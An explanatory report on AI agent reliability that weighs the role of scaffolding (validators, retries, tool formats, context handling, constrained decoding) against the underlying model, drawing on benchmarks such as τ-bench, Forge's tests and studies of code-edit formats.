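# How much of an AI agent's reliability comes from its scaffolding and how much from its model

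## What a scaffold does and what reliability means

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that engineers call a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold runs the searches, database queries or commands that the model requests, gives it the results and prompts it again, until the task is over. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) describes how the two divide the work in agents that repair software. The model reads the bug report and writes code, while the scaffold controls what information and tools the model gets, how many attempts it is allowed and which attempt becomes the answer.

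Developers usually compare agents by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, and publishing the share of tasks each one completes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that this share measures the model and the scaffold together. If an agent fails three refunds in ten, it may need a better model or a scaffold that notices when a request lacks a customer number, and a buyer cannot tell which from the published figure. People who test models for dangerous abilities face the same uncertainty, because a poor scaffold can hide what a model is able to do.

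### One refund, step by step

Customer service makes a convenient example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a set of simulated shop and airline enquiries in which a second language model plays the customer. In one of them a customer named Mei Davis wants to send back a water bottle that cost $54.04. (The original task adds a complication about exchanging other goods.)

The scaffold first assembles the prompt, which here contains the shop's policy, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the customer's latest message. The model plays no part in this step. Its output then determines whether the agent replies to the customer or requests a tool. A sensible first request would look up Davis's record by name and postcode, and a second would fetch the order.

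A model requests a tool by writing text, which the scaffold has to parse by finding the tool's name and arguments and checking that they fit the expected format. If the model drops a closing bracket, one scaffold might count the run as a failure, another might send back an error message and ask again, and a third might add the missing bracket and continue. The same model output can therefore lead to three different results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of work, in which the model proposes an action and the scaffold validates it, then executes, repairs or rejects it.

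Some scaffolds also inspect a well-formed request before acting on it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which rule-based checks intercept each call and let it pass, block it or return a correction such as "Missing required parameter user_id". The model revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If they all fail, the scaffold blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

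After the scaffold accepts a call, it runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which resends the accumulated history with every query. The model's only information about its earlier steps is what the scaffold includes in the prompt.

Once the model can see the order, it has to make the decisions that matter to the customer: whether the policy allows the return, whether Davis has confirmed it, which item goes back and which card gets the refund. If it names a card that is not on her profile, the shop's software returns "Error: payment not found" and the model can try another. That check is part of the tool, not the scaffold, though people can easily confuse the two when they assign credit. If the model names the wrong item from the right order, the request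 is still well formed, so a format check will let it through. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, and attributed 55% of them to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer.

In Codex, a turn ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Scaffolds commonly add their own stopping limit, as Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes, and Yao and colleagues set theirs at 30 actions. They then score the run by comparing the shop's database with the one correct final state and checking that the model gave the customer the right figures, so an agent fails if it announces a refund without issuing one.

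### The parts of a scaffold

| Part | What it settles | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions, policy and examples the model reads | The shop's rules on returns |
| Tool interface | Which actions the model can request, and in what format | Look-up and return tools, with their arguments |
| Context handling | How much of the history the model sees on each turn | Whether the order record is still there ten steps later |
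| Validators | Which steps or results the scaffold accepts | A check that the call contains a customer number |
| Retries | What follows a rejection, and how many times | Another attempt after a malformed request |
| Planning and roles | Whether one prompt covers everything or several divide the work | A separate review before the return goes out |
| Stopping rules | When the run ends | The limit of 30 actions |

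Engineers often call the validators and retries "guardrails", meaning components that catch or repair a faulty step, though elsewhere the word usually means a content filter. A minimal scaffold has almost no guardrails. It gives the model a handful of tools and runs a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

The best-known loop of this kind is ReAct, in which the model alternates between a line of reasoning and an action. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used it as the baseline for two more elaborate designs. In one, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then the same model receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. The other has three roles: a planner splits up the task, an actor does the pieces, and a rater reviews progress and either asks for revision or declares the work finished.

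Context handling is easy to overlook because short tasks barely need it. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one query, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that when the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The model then works from that list, so if the customer's card number was left out, the model no longer has it.

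### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently an agent completes a task over repeated runs. A capable agent can be unreliable because language models are not deterministic, so the same prompt can lead to a correct refund on one run and a wrong one on another. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that this holds even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero.

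Researchers use three measures to keep the ideas separate. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k do. For a task on which the agent succeeds 70% of the time, with four independent runs:

- pass@1 = 0.7, or 70%
- pass@4 = 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992, or 99%
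- pass^4 = 0.7⁴ = 0.240, or 24%

All three figures describe the same agent. The 99% is useful for judging whether the task is within the model's reach, while a shop with a queue of customers needs the 24%. If a program can recognise a correct answer, as a test suite can for some code, the scaffold can keep sampling until an answer passes, which turns a high pass@k into a high success rate for the user. Kapoor and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, simply retrying against the example tests did as well as the elaborate agent designs of the day. The shop can't do this with refunds, because it has no such test suite and can't issue several refunds and then keep the best one.

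Nobody observes these probabilities directly. Yao and colleagues estimate them from n runs of a task, of which c succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The final score averages the per-task values, so two agents that both succeed in 70% of single runs can have very different pass^4 scores. If one agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is 24%. If the other always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 70%. More retries would help the first agent a great deal but wouldn't help the second at all. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so a good part of its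 success must have come from tasks it got right nearly every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. Its definition has four dimensions, which are consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure causes. The paper measures the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so the 70% task scores only 0.16, while an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score of 1. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, since predictable failures are easier to plan around, but pass^k is closer to what a customer means by reliable.

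Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks. They used only one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that others could produce quite different profiles. The study shows that better models inside a fixed scaffold did not become much more reliable, but it did not test the effect of changing the scaffold.

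### How errors compound

A refund takes perhaps five steps, and an error at any step can make it fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. At 95% per step, the probability that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Zambelli (2026) uses this figure in *Forge* to explain why models that handle single tool calls well still fail at whole workflows. At 90% per step, the probability is 59%.

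The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can get before the success rate falls below some level s. The answer is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of one half, an agent with 95% accuracy per step can complete about 14 steps, and one with 99% accuracy can complete about 69. The gain is the same whether the extra four points come from a better model or from a scaffold that catches most of the errors.

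Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume that steps are independent, accuracy stays constant and the agent never corrects itself. Checks in a scaffold are meant to change the last of these. The other two assumptions did not hold in their experiment, in which a model only had to look up a number for each word it received and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models managed the first step almost perfectly, but the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the history, later accuracy dropped further, which suggests that past mistakes make new ones more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. For other models, a retry that leaves the failed attempt in the prompt may make another error more likely.

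Evidence from fuller agent tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models' success on short and long tasks, and finds that several decline faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Independent errors would predict 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the predicted 34%, so some models must decline more slowly than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, which seems right. The 77% is a starting point for thinking about a five-step task, but a poor forecast for any particular agent.

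### Base model scores and the dispute over them

This report uses "base model" as people who build agents do, to mean the model inside the scaffold, whatever its training. Guo and colleagues use the term this way when they discuss improving a scaffold around a fixed base model. A base model score is therefore the score of a finished model with no scaffold or a minimal one. People who train models use the term differently, for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or use tools.

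A model can answer a quiz question without a scaffold, but processing a refund requires one because something has to run the tools. Even simple loops differ. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small trial of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. On the same 15 retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.667 when it requested tools through its built-in format and 0.400 in a ReAct loop. The gap is four tasks, and each scaffold was run only once, so chance may account for some of it. Still, anyone who quotes a base model score ought to say which loop produced it.

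Researchers disagree about how much a better scaffold can add to such a score. Zambelli argues that the scaffold provides most of the reliability, and that small models trail leading ones mainly because of the framework around them. Bulut, analyzing public leaderboards, attributes most of the result to the model and a much smaller share to the scaffold. Starace's comparison suggests a third position, that a score describes one model in one scaffold and that the question can't be answered for either alone.

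## The case for scaffolding: validation and retries around a small model

Antoine Zambelli, AI Director at Texas Instruments, built Forge to run agents around the clock on home hardware without paying for a commercial model. The small models that fit on such hardware kept failing partway through multi-step tasks. In *Show HN*, his May 2026 post announcing Forge on the Hacker News forum, Zambelli treats this as a problem of mechanical reliability and reports that a better scaffold fixes nearly all of it.

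Small models often choose a sensible next action but format the request incorrectly or write a sentence where they should have called a tool. A program can detect these errors without understanding the task and describe them to the model, which still has the whole conversation in its prompt and usually gets the request right on a later attempt. Because errors compound, repairing most of them raises the completion rate a great deal. If that is right, much of a larger model's advantage in everyday agent work comes from making fewer of these errors, and a scaffold can supply the same advantage for much less money. Zambelli calls this part of the advantage the mechanical gap. The rest is an intelligence gap, which appears only in scenarios that need a lot of reasoning.

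### What each guardrail repairs

Suppose a small model is handling Mei Davis's refund and calls a tool named "refund_order", which the shop doesn't have. Forge's response validation checks every tool call against the list of available tools, so it rejects this one before anything runs.

Rescue parsing handles requests that have the right content in the wrong format. Model families learn different conventions in training. Mistral's models often put a bracketed marker before the tool's name, while Qwen's wrap the request in XML tags. A scaffold that expects another format treats both as ordinary text. As Zambelli explains in Forge's documentation, the program searches the text for these patterns and converts any request it finds to the standard form, which saves a second query to the model.

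Sometimes the model writes something like "I'll look up that order now" and stops, leaving no request to rescue. Forge then adds a retry message to the conversation, telling the model that it must call a tool, and queries it again, up to three times by default. These messages describe only what was wrong with the form of the response. Zambelli reasons that the model already has the details of the task, and that tailoring a message to every possible mistake would require a massive library of messages.

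Forge demands a tool call every time, but sometimes the model needs to talk to the customer. Forge therefore adds an artificial tool called "respond", whose only argument is a message. If the model needs Davis to confirm the return, it calls "respond" with the question, and Forge delivers the question as plain text. Zambelli considers this essential for models with about 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model, counted by the "8B" in its name), which can't reliably choose between text and a tool call.

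Zambelli illustrates step enforcement with an agent that has to fetch, analyse and report a company's third-quarter sales. If the model calls the analysis tool first, Forge blocks the call and returns a message that the data must be fetched first. The developer must declare such rules in advance. *forge-guardrails 0.1.2*, the guide to a version of Forge in the Rust programming language, also describes required steps. The model can take them in any order, but all of them must succeed before it calls the tool that ends the task.

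Error recovery covers well-formed requests that fail when the tool runs, for example because the model got Davis's postcode wrong. Forge passes the error to the model and lets it try again. It has a separate error for searches that run properly but find nothing. Zambelli points out that without this error, the loop marks the step as complete and all later steps use the empty result.

Context compaction shortens long conversation histories on small machines. When a model and its conversation outgrow the graphics card's memory, Ollama and Llamafile, two common programs for running models at home, switch to the computer's main processor without warning, which makes the model 10 to 100 times slower. Forge checks the memory at startup, limits the length of the history and shortens it when necessary.

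The checks take milliseconds, but every retry requires another query, so a guarded run often lasts longer than an unguarded one that crashes early. Forge retries only the failed call. Restarting the whole task would be simpler, but it is dangerous when actions have real effects. If an agent has booked a flight and then gets the hotel request wrong, starting again could book the flight twice.

### The results and the ablation

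Zambelli tested Forge on short workflows, each with its own tools. The easiest takes two steps, and harder ones include dead ends and misleading names. Each workflow ran 50 times in every configuration, which was a combination of a model, the software that ran it and the format it used to request tools. The main comparison was between Ministral 8B, on a $600 graphics card, and Claude Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

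| Test suite | Model | Without Forge | With Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios | Ministral 8B | about 53% | 99.3% |
| Original scenarios | Claude Sonnet | 87.2% | 100% |
| Later suite of 26 | An 8B local model | single digits | 84% |
| Later suite of 26 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 98% |

On the original scenarios, the small model scored within a point of Sonnet when both used Forge, and about 12 points above Sonnet when only the small model used it. Without Forge, leading commercial models completed between 49% and 87% of runs.

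The conference abstract lists nine scenarios and more than 50 configurations, while the launch post lists 18 scenarios and 97 configurations for the same paper. The scores fit 18 scenarios better. At 50 runs per scenario, 18 scenarios make 900 runs, and 785 successes out of 900 rounds to Sonnet's 87.2%. Nine scenarios make 450 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 450 rounds to that score. Zambelli's later documentation also describes an original tier of 18 scenarios. With 18 scenarios, the 8B model's 99.3% means about six failures in 900 runs.

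Zambelli then ran an ablation, switching off one guardrail at a time to see how much the score fell. Removing retry messages lowered the score by 24 to 49 points, depending on the model. Removing error recovery lowered it by about 10 points, a statistically significant drop for every model tested. Step enforcement mattered only for models that tended to take steps out of order, and neither rescue parsing nor context compaction had a significant effect.

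Rescue parsing may still be useful despite the last result. If Forge doesn't rescue a misformatted request, a retry message will usually prompt the model to write it again. An ablation that removes one part at a time will understate the value of parts that overlap in this way. Zambelli's documentation describes rescue parsing as the biggest practical improvement for Mistral's models, which could still be true if it saves a query without changing the final score.

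### Serving software as a hidden variable

Serving software loads a model's weights, feeds the conversation to it and returns its output. The choice of software can change a model's score, though most people who compare models treat it as a background detail. In Zambelli's tests, the same Mistral-Nemo 12B weights scored 7% when served with llama-server and 83% with Llamafile. The conference abstract reports a similar swing, from 0% to 78%, without naming the model.

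Those runs differed in both the server program and the way the model called tools. On llama-server the model used native function calling, in which the server inserts the tool descriptions into the prompt using the model's own template and extracts the tool requests from its output. On Llamafile it used prompt mode, in which the scaffold does both itself. Zambelli later gave enough detail to separate the two effects. When llama-server also ran in prompt mode, it scored within four or five points of Llamafile. Ollama, which uses native function calling, scored roughly halfway between the extremes. The choice of program therefore made a difference of around 40 points when the server handled the tool format, but little difference when the scaffold did.

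Zambelli suspects that the function-calling template for Mistral-Nemo is broken on llama-server, but has not found the cause. Other model families showed smaller differences, so the most extreme case may reflect one faulty template more than the effect of serving software in general. Zambelli has since dropped Mistral-Nemo from the test suite, along with other older models that scored below 30% unguarded.

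A published score for a downloadable model is hard to interpret without the name of the server and the tool format. A tester who used only llama-server's native mode would have concluded that Mistral-Nemo could hardly use tools. The same problem complicates comparisons between model sizes. According to the conference abstract, 8B models beat 14B models from the same family in several configurations. This could reflect how well each model suited its server as much as how well it reasoned.

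### The harder suite and the falling baseline

Several configurations had reached 100% on the original scenarios, so Zambelli added eight that demand more reasoning. Before version 0.7.0 of Forge, Zambelli reported that the best 8B configuration scored 86.5% on the full suite of 26 scenarios and 76% on its hardest tier. Sonnet 4.6, measured on the same version, scored 98%. Both models had the guardrails, and the gap between them grew from less than one point on the original scenarios to about 12 points with the harder ones included. How close a small model comes to a large one evidently depends on how much reasoning the test requires.

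The unguarded scores are harder to explain. An 8B model that completed 53% of the original runs now completes fewer than 10%. The new scenarios can't account for the whole drop. Even if the model failed every run of them, its score on the full suite would be 53% × 18/26, or about 37%.

*Releases* (2026), Forge's change log, records several other changes but gives no reason for the drop. Cutting weak models from the suite would not lower the score of a model that remained. Version 0.7.0 changed how Forge delivers some error messages, but an unguarded run doesn't receive them. The most likely cause is a change of configuration. Zambelli ran every model in the paper at the same temperature and later switched to settings recommended for each model. The best 8B configuration on the later suite also runs in prompt mode, where an unguarded loop may lose many requests that a parser could have recovered.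 The guarded scores are slight evidence for this too. If the best configuration scored 86.5% overall and 76% on the eight new scenarios, it must have scored about 91% on the original 18, well below the paper's 99.3%.

The gain in the later headline, "single digits to 84%", looks much larger than the paper's 46 points only because the starting score fell, whatever the cause. It is not evidence that Forge improved. On the 21 configurations in both the 0.6.0 and 0.7.0 results, the average score rose by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

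### What 0% error recovery means

Without the retry mechanism, every model scored 0% on error recovery, including the best commercial ones. Zambelli calls this "Not a capability gap, an architectural absence." That is probably correct, but then the zero isn't much of an experimental finding, because no model can recover from an error if the loop stops at the first one.

The evidence suggests that the unguarded loop did stop in this way. Zambelli has said that unguarded runs tend to fail fast. A user who tried Forge on another small model, Ternary Bonsai 8B, posted a breakdown of 72 unguarded runs, of which 48 never finished. The breakdown lists one error for each unfinished run, 42 in tool calls and six in tool execution.

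This matters most for the claim that an 8B model with Forge beats Sonnet alone. Sonnet fell 12.8 points short of a perfect score, and removing error recovery lowered every model's score by about 10 points. Most of Sonnet's shortfall may therefore come from a loop that gave it no chance to respond to an error. Ordinary scaffolds, including the simple loop in τ-bench, give models that chance. According to *Releases*, Forge's change log, all of its Claude results before version 0.7.5 also had extended thinking switched off, so Sonnet did not reason at length before acting. *Releases* calls this "the wrong baseline for a reasoning-flavored suite".

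Zambelli agreed that popular coding scaffolds already return errors to the model, and expected Forge to make little or no difference there for the best models. For small models, Zambelli said, a message that lists the available tools works better than a raw error, which shows that something went wrong but not what to do next. Some servers also reject a malformed request outright, so no error reaches the model.

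Both points are plausible, but the ablation doesn't test them. Testing them would require running the same 8B model in an ordinary loop that returns raw error messages and comparing the results with Forge's. Until someone does this, the rise from 53% to 99% combines the effect of Forge's messages with the effect of not crashing. The 24 to 49 points for retry messages are better evidence than the zero, because they vary between models and so must partly reflect how often each model gets a request wrong. An ordinary loop would probably recover some of those points as well.

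### Fixed steps, and an author who wrote the test

A commenter on Zambelli's launch post objected that Forge seemed to be workflow automation, useful only when the developer knows the order of the steps in advance. Zambelli replied that a developer can supply the tools and let the model call them in any order, with every guardrail except step enforcement still active. The ablation supports this, since most of the gain came from retry messages, which don't depend on the order of steps.

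The objection is stronger against the test than against the program. *Rust Eval Guide*, which accompanies the Rust version, lists scenarios with names like "basic_2step" and "sequential_3step". Tasks like these have a short route to the answer worked out in advance, and the model mostly has to follow it without making mistakes, which favours a tool designed to prevent them. Zambelli describes the suite as a stress test of the recovery loop, not a measure of an agent's overall quality. That is a much narrower claim than the launch post's headline.

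Longer tasks appear to bring other problems. In Zambelli's own coding agent, models of around 14B parameters began to lose track of the conversation well before they reached their context limit. They could complete tasks of 50 or 60 tool calls, but Zambelli would not trust them with more than one such task per session.

Another reader asked how Zambelli knew the guardrails weren't overfitted to the test, or tuned so closely to its scenarios that they would fail elsewhere. Zambelli acknowledged the risk, having written both the guardrails and the test, but gave three reasons to think it was small. The guardrails' messages contain nothing specific to any scenario. Zambelli finished the guardrails using the original 18 scenarios, then added eight harder ones without adjusting anything, and the improvement remained. Forge also worked in unrelated projects, where most of the changes it needed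 had nothing to do with guardrails.

The second reason is the most convincing, because scenarios that were not used in the design are a fair check on overfitting. They are a weaker check on the baseline, because the same person chose the new scenarios and wrote the unguarded loop. If that loop is unusually fragile, Forge would look good on both the old and new scenarios.

Independent evidence is limited. The Rust version borrows Zambelli's scenarios and uses them only for quick checks that the software works, so it doesn't provide any. In the comments on Zambelli's post, the developer of a similar system reported that it raised the scores of 13B models from about 20% to 100% on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The comment doesn't explain how the developer chose the tasks, so the 100% is hard to interpret.

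The Ternary Bonsai test is more informative, though it is small and also uses Zambelli's scenarios. Its author recorded whether each run finished and, separately, whether the answer was correct:

| Scenarios | Runs | Finished, without → with Forge | Correct, without → with Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad selection | 72 | 24 → 72 | 18 → 48 |
| Advanced reasoning | 24 | 9 → 24 | 3 → 3 |

On the broad selection, Forge more than doubled the correct answers, which supports Zambelli's view that many failures are mechanical. On the reasoning scenarios, every run finished with Forge, but no more were correct than without it. Runs that finished with a wrong answer rose from 6 to 24 on the broad selection and from 6 to 21 on the reasoning scenarios. In a shop, some refunds that used to fail with an error message would now go through with the wrong item or amount, with no error to alert the staff.

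## The case for scaffolding: tool interfaces and context handling

Forge repairs a model's mistakes after they happen. A scaffold can also prevent mistakes by requiring actions in a form that the model can write reliably. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models, like people, need interfaces designed for them. They gave their agent a few simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 real software bugs, compared with 11% when it used an ordinary command line.

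Much of the later evidence comes from code editing, where a model can express the same change in several ways.

### One edit in three formats

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, but its software has the comparison the wrong way round:

```
def can_return(order):
    return order.days > 30
```

The fix is to change `>` to `<=`. A model that understands this still has to tell the scaffold which line to change.

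With exact text replacement, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new:

```
old: return order.days > 30
new: return order.days <= 30
```

In a text-replacement edit, the scaffold searches the file for the old text, so the edit fails if the model misquotes it. The edit can also go wrong if that text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) measured this second problem by generating edits mechanically from known correct answers, which ruled out model errors. Text replacement still produced the right file only 81% to 94% of the time, and every failure involved repeated text.

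A patch identifies the place by line number:

```
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def can_return(order):
-    return order.days > 30
+    return order.days <= 30
```

The minus sign marks a line to remove and the plus sign a line to add. The header shows that the block starts at line 1 and is two lines long, both before and after the change. Repeated text is no longer a problem, but the model now has to count lines. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models struggle to produce exact line numbers and offsets, even when the code they read has numbered lines. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) notes that text replacement avoids this difficulty.

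The third format, hashline, labels each line with its number and a short hash, which is a code computed from the line's content. The model might see this (the hashes here are invented):

```
1:a3|def can_return(order):
2:f1|    return order.days > 30
```

The model then asks to replace line 2:f1 and writes only the new line, without quoting the old one or counting anything. If the file has changed since the model read it, the hash will probably no longer match, and the scaffold will reject the edit.

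### Bölük's test and a replication

Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains a coding agent called oh-my-pi, devised hashline and tested it in February 2026. For *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), Bölük took files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and introduced small bugs, such as a flipped true/false value or a missing early return. He gave 16 models a plain description of each bug and asked them to fix it. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times in every format. Fixes were scored on whether they restored the original file, so an unusual but valid fix could count as a failure.

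Nearly every model did worst with patches. Hashline matched or beat text replacement for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline. Larger models also struggled with patches, which failed 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Bölük concludes that the patch format had hidden almost all of Grok Code Fast 1's coding ability. That seems right, since a model that couldn't understand the bugs would have failed in every format.

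However, the tenfold rise is relative to the worst format. According to Bölük, most coding agents use text replacement, and the improvement over that is much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, five points above its best result with an established format. Bölük suspects that OpenAI tunes its coding models to write the patches that Codex expects, so other models may fail to write them correctly partly because the format is unfamiliar.

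A developer who goes by nwyin repeated the comparison between text replacement and hashline in three programming languages. nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace* reports these success rates, with text replacement first and hashline second:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

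Each figure comes from 20 tasks with one attempt at each, so a single task is worth five points. In total, the models completed 143 of 180 tasks with text replacement and 136 with hashline. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. Python may be an exception, because the models completed nine fewer of its 60 tasks with hashline. nwyin suggests that Python's reliance on indentation may make edits by line more error-prone, and concludes that neither format is a clear winner.

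The replication also casts doubt on one explanation for hashline's success. Bölük argues that text replacement fails because models must reproduce every space perfectly. Of the 20 failed replacements that nwyin examined, only one was caused by spacing. In about 11, the model quoted text that wasn't in the file at all, and in about eight it copied line numbers into the quotation. According to nwyin, Bölük's setup, unlike the replication, also gave models feedback from a code checker, which may have interacted with the edit format.

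nwyin didn't test patches, so the replication leaves Bölük's largest effect untouched. The two results fit together reasonably well. A format that a model can't write will ruin its score, but once a model can handle two formats, the choice between them makes little difference. nwyin found a much larger gap between models than between formats, and advises developers to choose a better model before worrying about how it edits files.

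The set of available actions can matter outside programming too. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a timeline editor that people and agents operate through the same action language. When its developers replaced that language with a catalogue of ten operations and kept the rest of the scaffold the same, successful trials fell from 92 of 93 to 65. The agent also made about three times as many changes per trial.

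### What the minimal adapter lacked

Patches also account for a large jump in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests general-purpose agents on 350 real software issues. The scoring program accepts only patches, which agents like OpenClaw don't normally submit, so the researchers needed an adapter to connect the agents to it.

The minimal adapter placed OpenClaw in the right environment and sent it the task, but left the model to write out the patch as text. With GLM 5.1 as the model, 69.1% of the submitted patches could not be applied to the code. A wrong line number or a missing final line break was enough to cause this. The full adapter let the model edit the files with its usual tools, then generated the patch with Git, a program that tracks changes to code. These failures fell below 1.5%, and the share of issues solved rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three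 runs.

The published figures allow a rough check on how much of that rise was mechanical. With the minimal adapter, about 108 of the 350 patches could be applied, and about 68 of those (63%) solved the issue, not far below the full adapter's 71.2%. The patches that could be applied may have been for easier issues, but GLM 5.1 could evidently fix many more bugs than the 19.3% it solved with the minimal adapter.

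The 52-point gain is a poor guide to what better scaffold design usually adds, because few developers would release an agent that required handwritten patches. Zheng and colleagues also compared seven working scaffolds, all with full adapters. The best and worst differed by about 10 points with GLM 5.1 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 24 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. These differences are still large, yet benchmark tables often omit the choice of scaffold.

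### Constrained decoding

Even strong models sometimes get a tool's format wrong. In *4th July 2026*, Willison (2026) relays a report that newer Claude models add invented fields when they call the edit tool in Pi, another developer's coding agent, though the edit itself is usually correct. Pi rejects the call and asks the model to try again, as Forge would. Constrained decoding can make this kind of mistake impossible, and Bölük's tool now includes a grammar for constrained decoding, according to its documentation page, *edit*.

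A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software converts the required format into rules about which tokens may come next. It sets the probability of every token the rules forbid to zero and scales up the rest to add to one. If a calendar tool requires a whole number of minutes, the model can't write "half an hour" in that field.

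Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what this does to the chance of a correct answer. Let P be the probability that the model would write the correct answer freely, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along that answer. With the constraint, the probability becomes

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be lower than P. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60%, and at one step the model gives 20% of its probability to tokens that would break the format. Blocking them raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

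The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning are the same with and without the constraint, and that the format permits the correct answer. The constraint also doesn't prevent wrong answers that fit the format. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), limiting models to the names of real functions eliminated invented names, but without reasoning first, a 1.5B model still chose the wrong real function 24.5% of the time and a 7B model 9.5%.

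*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of such an error. A user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The constrained model produces a request with the right person, date, time and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The request is still valid, so any calendar program would accept it. Across Ray's main tests, on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, a strict format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

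The loss is smaller for software that can only use valid output. The constraint reduced the share of outputs that were both correct and usable only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without it were in malformed objects. It also raised the share of valid but wrong outputs from 49.5% to 88.9%, which is more worrying because a format check doesn't catch them.

### Whether constraints harm reasoning

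*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking models for a format lowered their accuracy more than enforcing the format did. Results like Ray's have led many developers to believe that constrained decoding, which enforces the format, makes models reason worse. On problems in mathematics, science and logic, asking six open-weight models to answer in a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the models solved the problem in ordinary prose and put the answer into the format afterwards. Three of the newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

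Nguyen and colleagues went further and compared constrained decoding with free writing using the same prompt and expected format. Constrained decoding did at least as well across models from 1.7B to 32B parameters. It helped most when the rules restricted the answer itself, such as by requiring exactly four letters. This supports Ray's advice to "reason free, constrain late".

It also makes one of Ray's results puzzling. On 200 calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B got all the details right 91.5% of the time when the prompt only asked for the format, but 48.0% of the time under a strict constraint. Every output was valid in both cases, so the constraint should have had little to block. The two setups may have differed in some other way, perhaps in the prompt or the order of the fields. The drop is a reason to be cautious about that setup, but it is weak evidence that blocking tokens harms reasoning.

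Constraints do clear damage when they rule out the correct action. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) traced why a working agent had stopped using its tools. Its developers had required a certain format for the final answer, and the serving software applied that format from the first token. The tokens that begin a tool call didn't fit the format, so the model couldn't write them and went straight to a well-formed answer without looking anything up. Letting the model finish its tool calls before applying the format fixed the problem.

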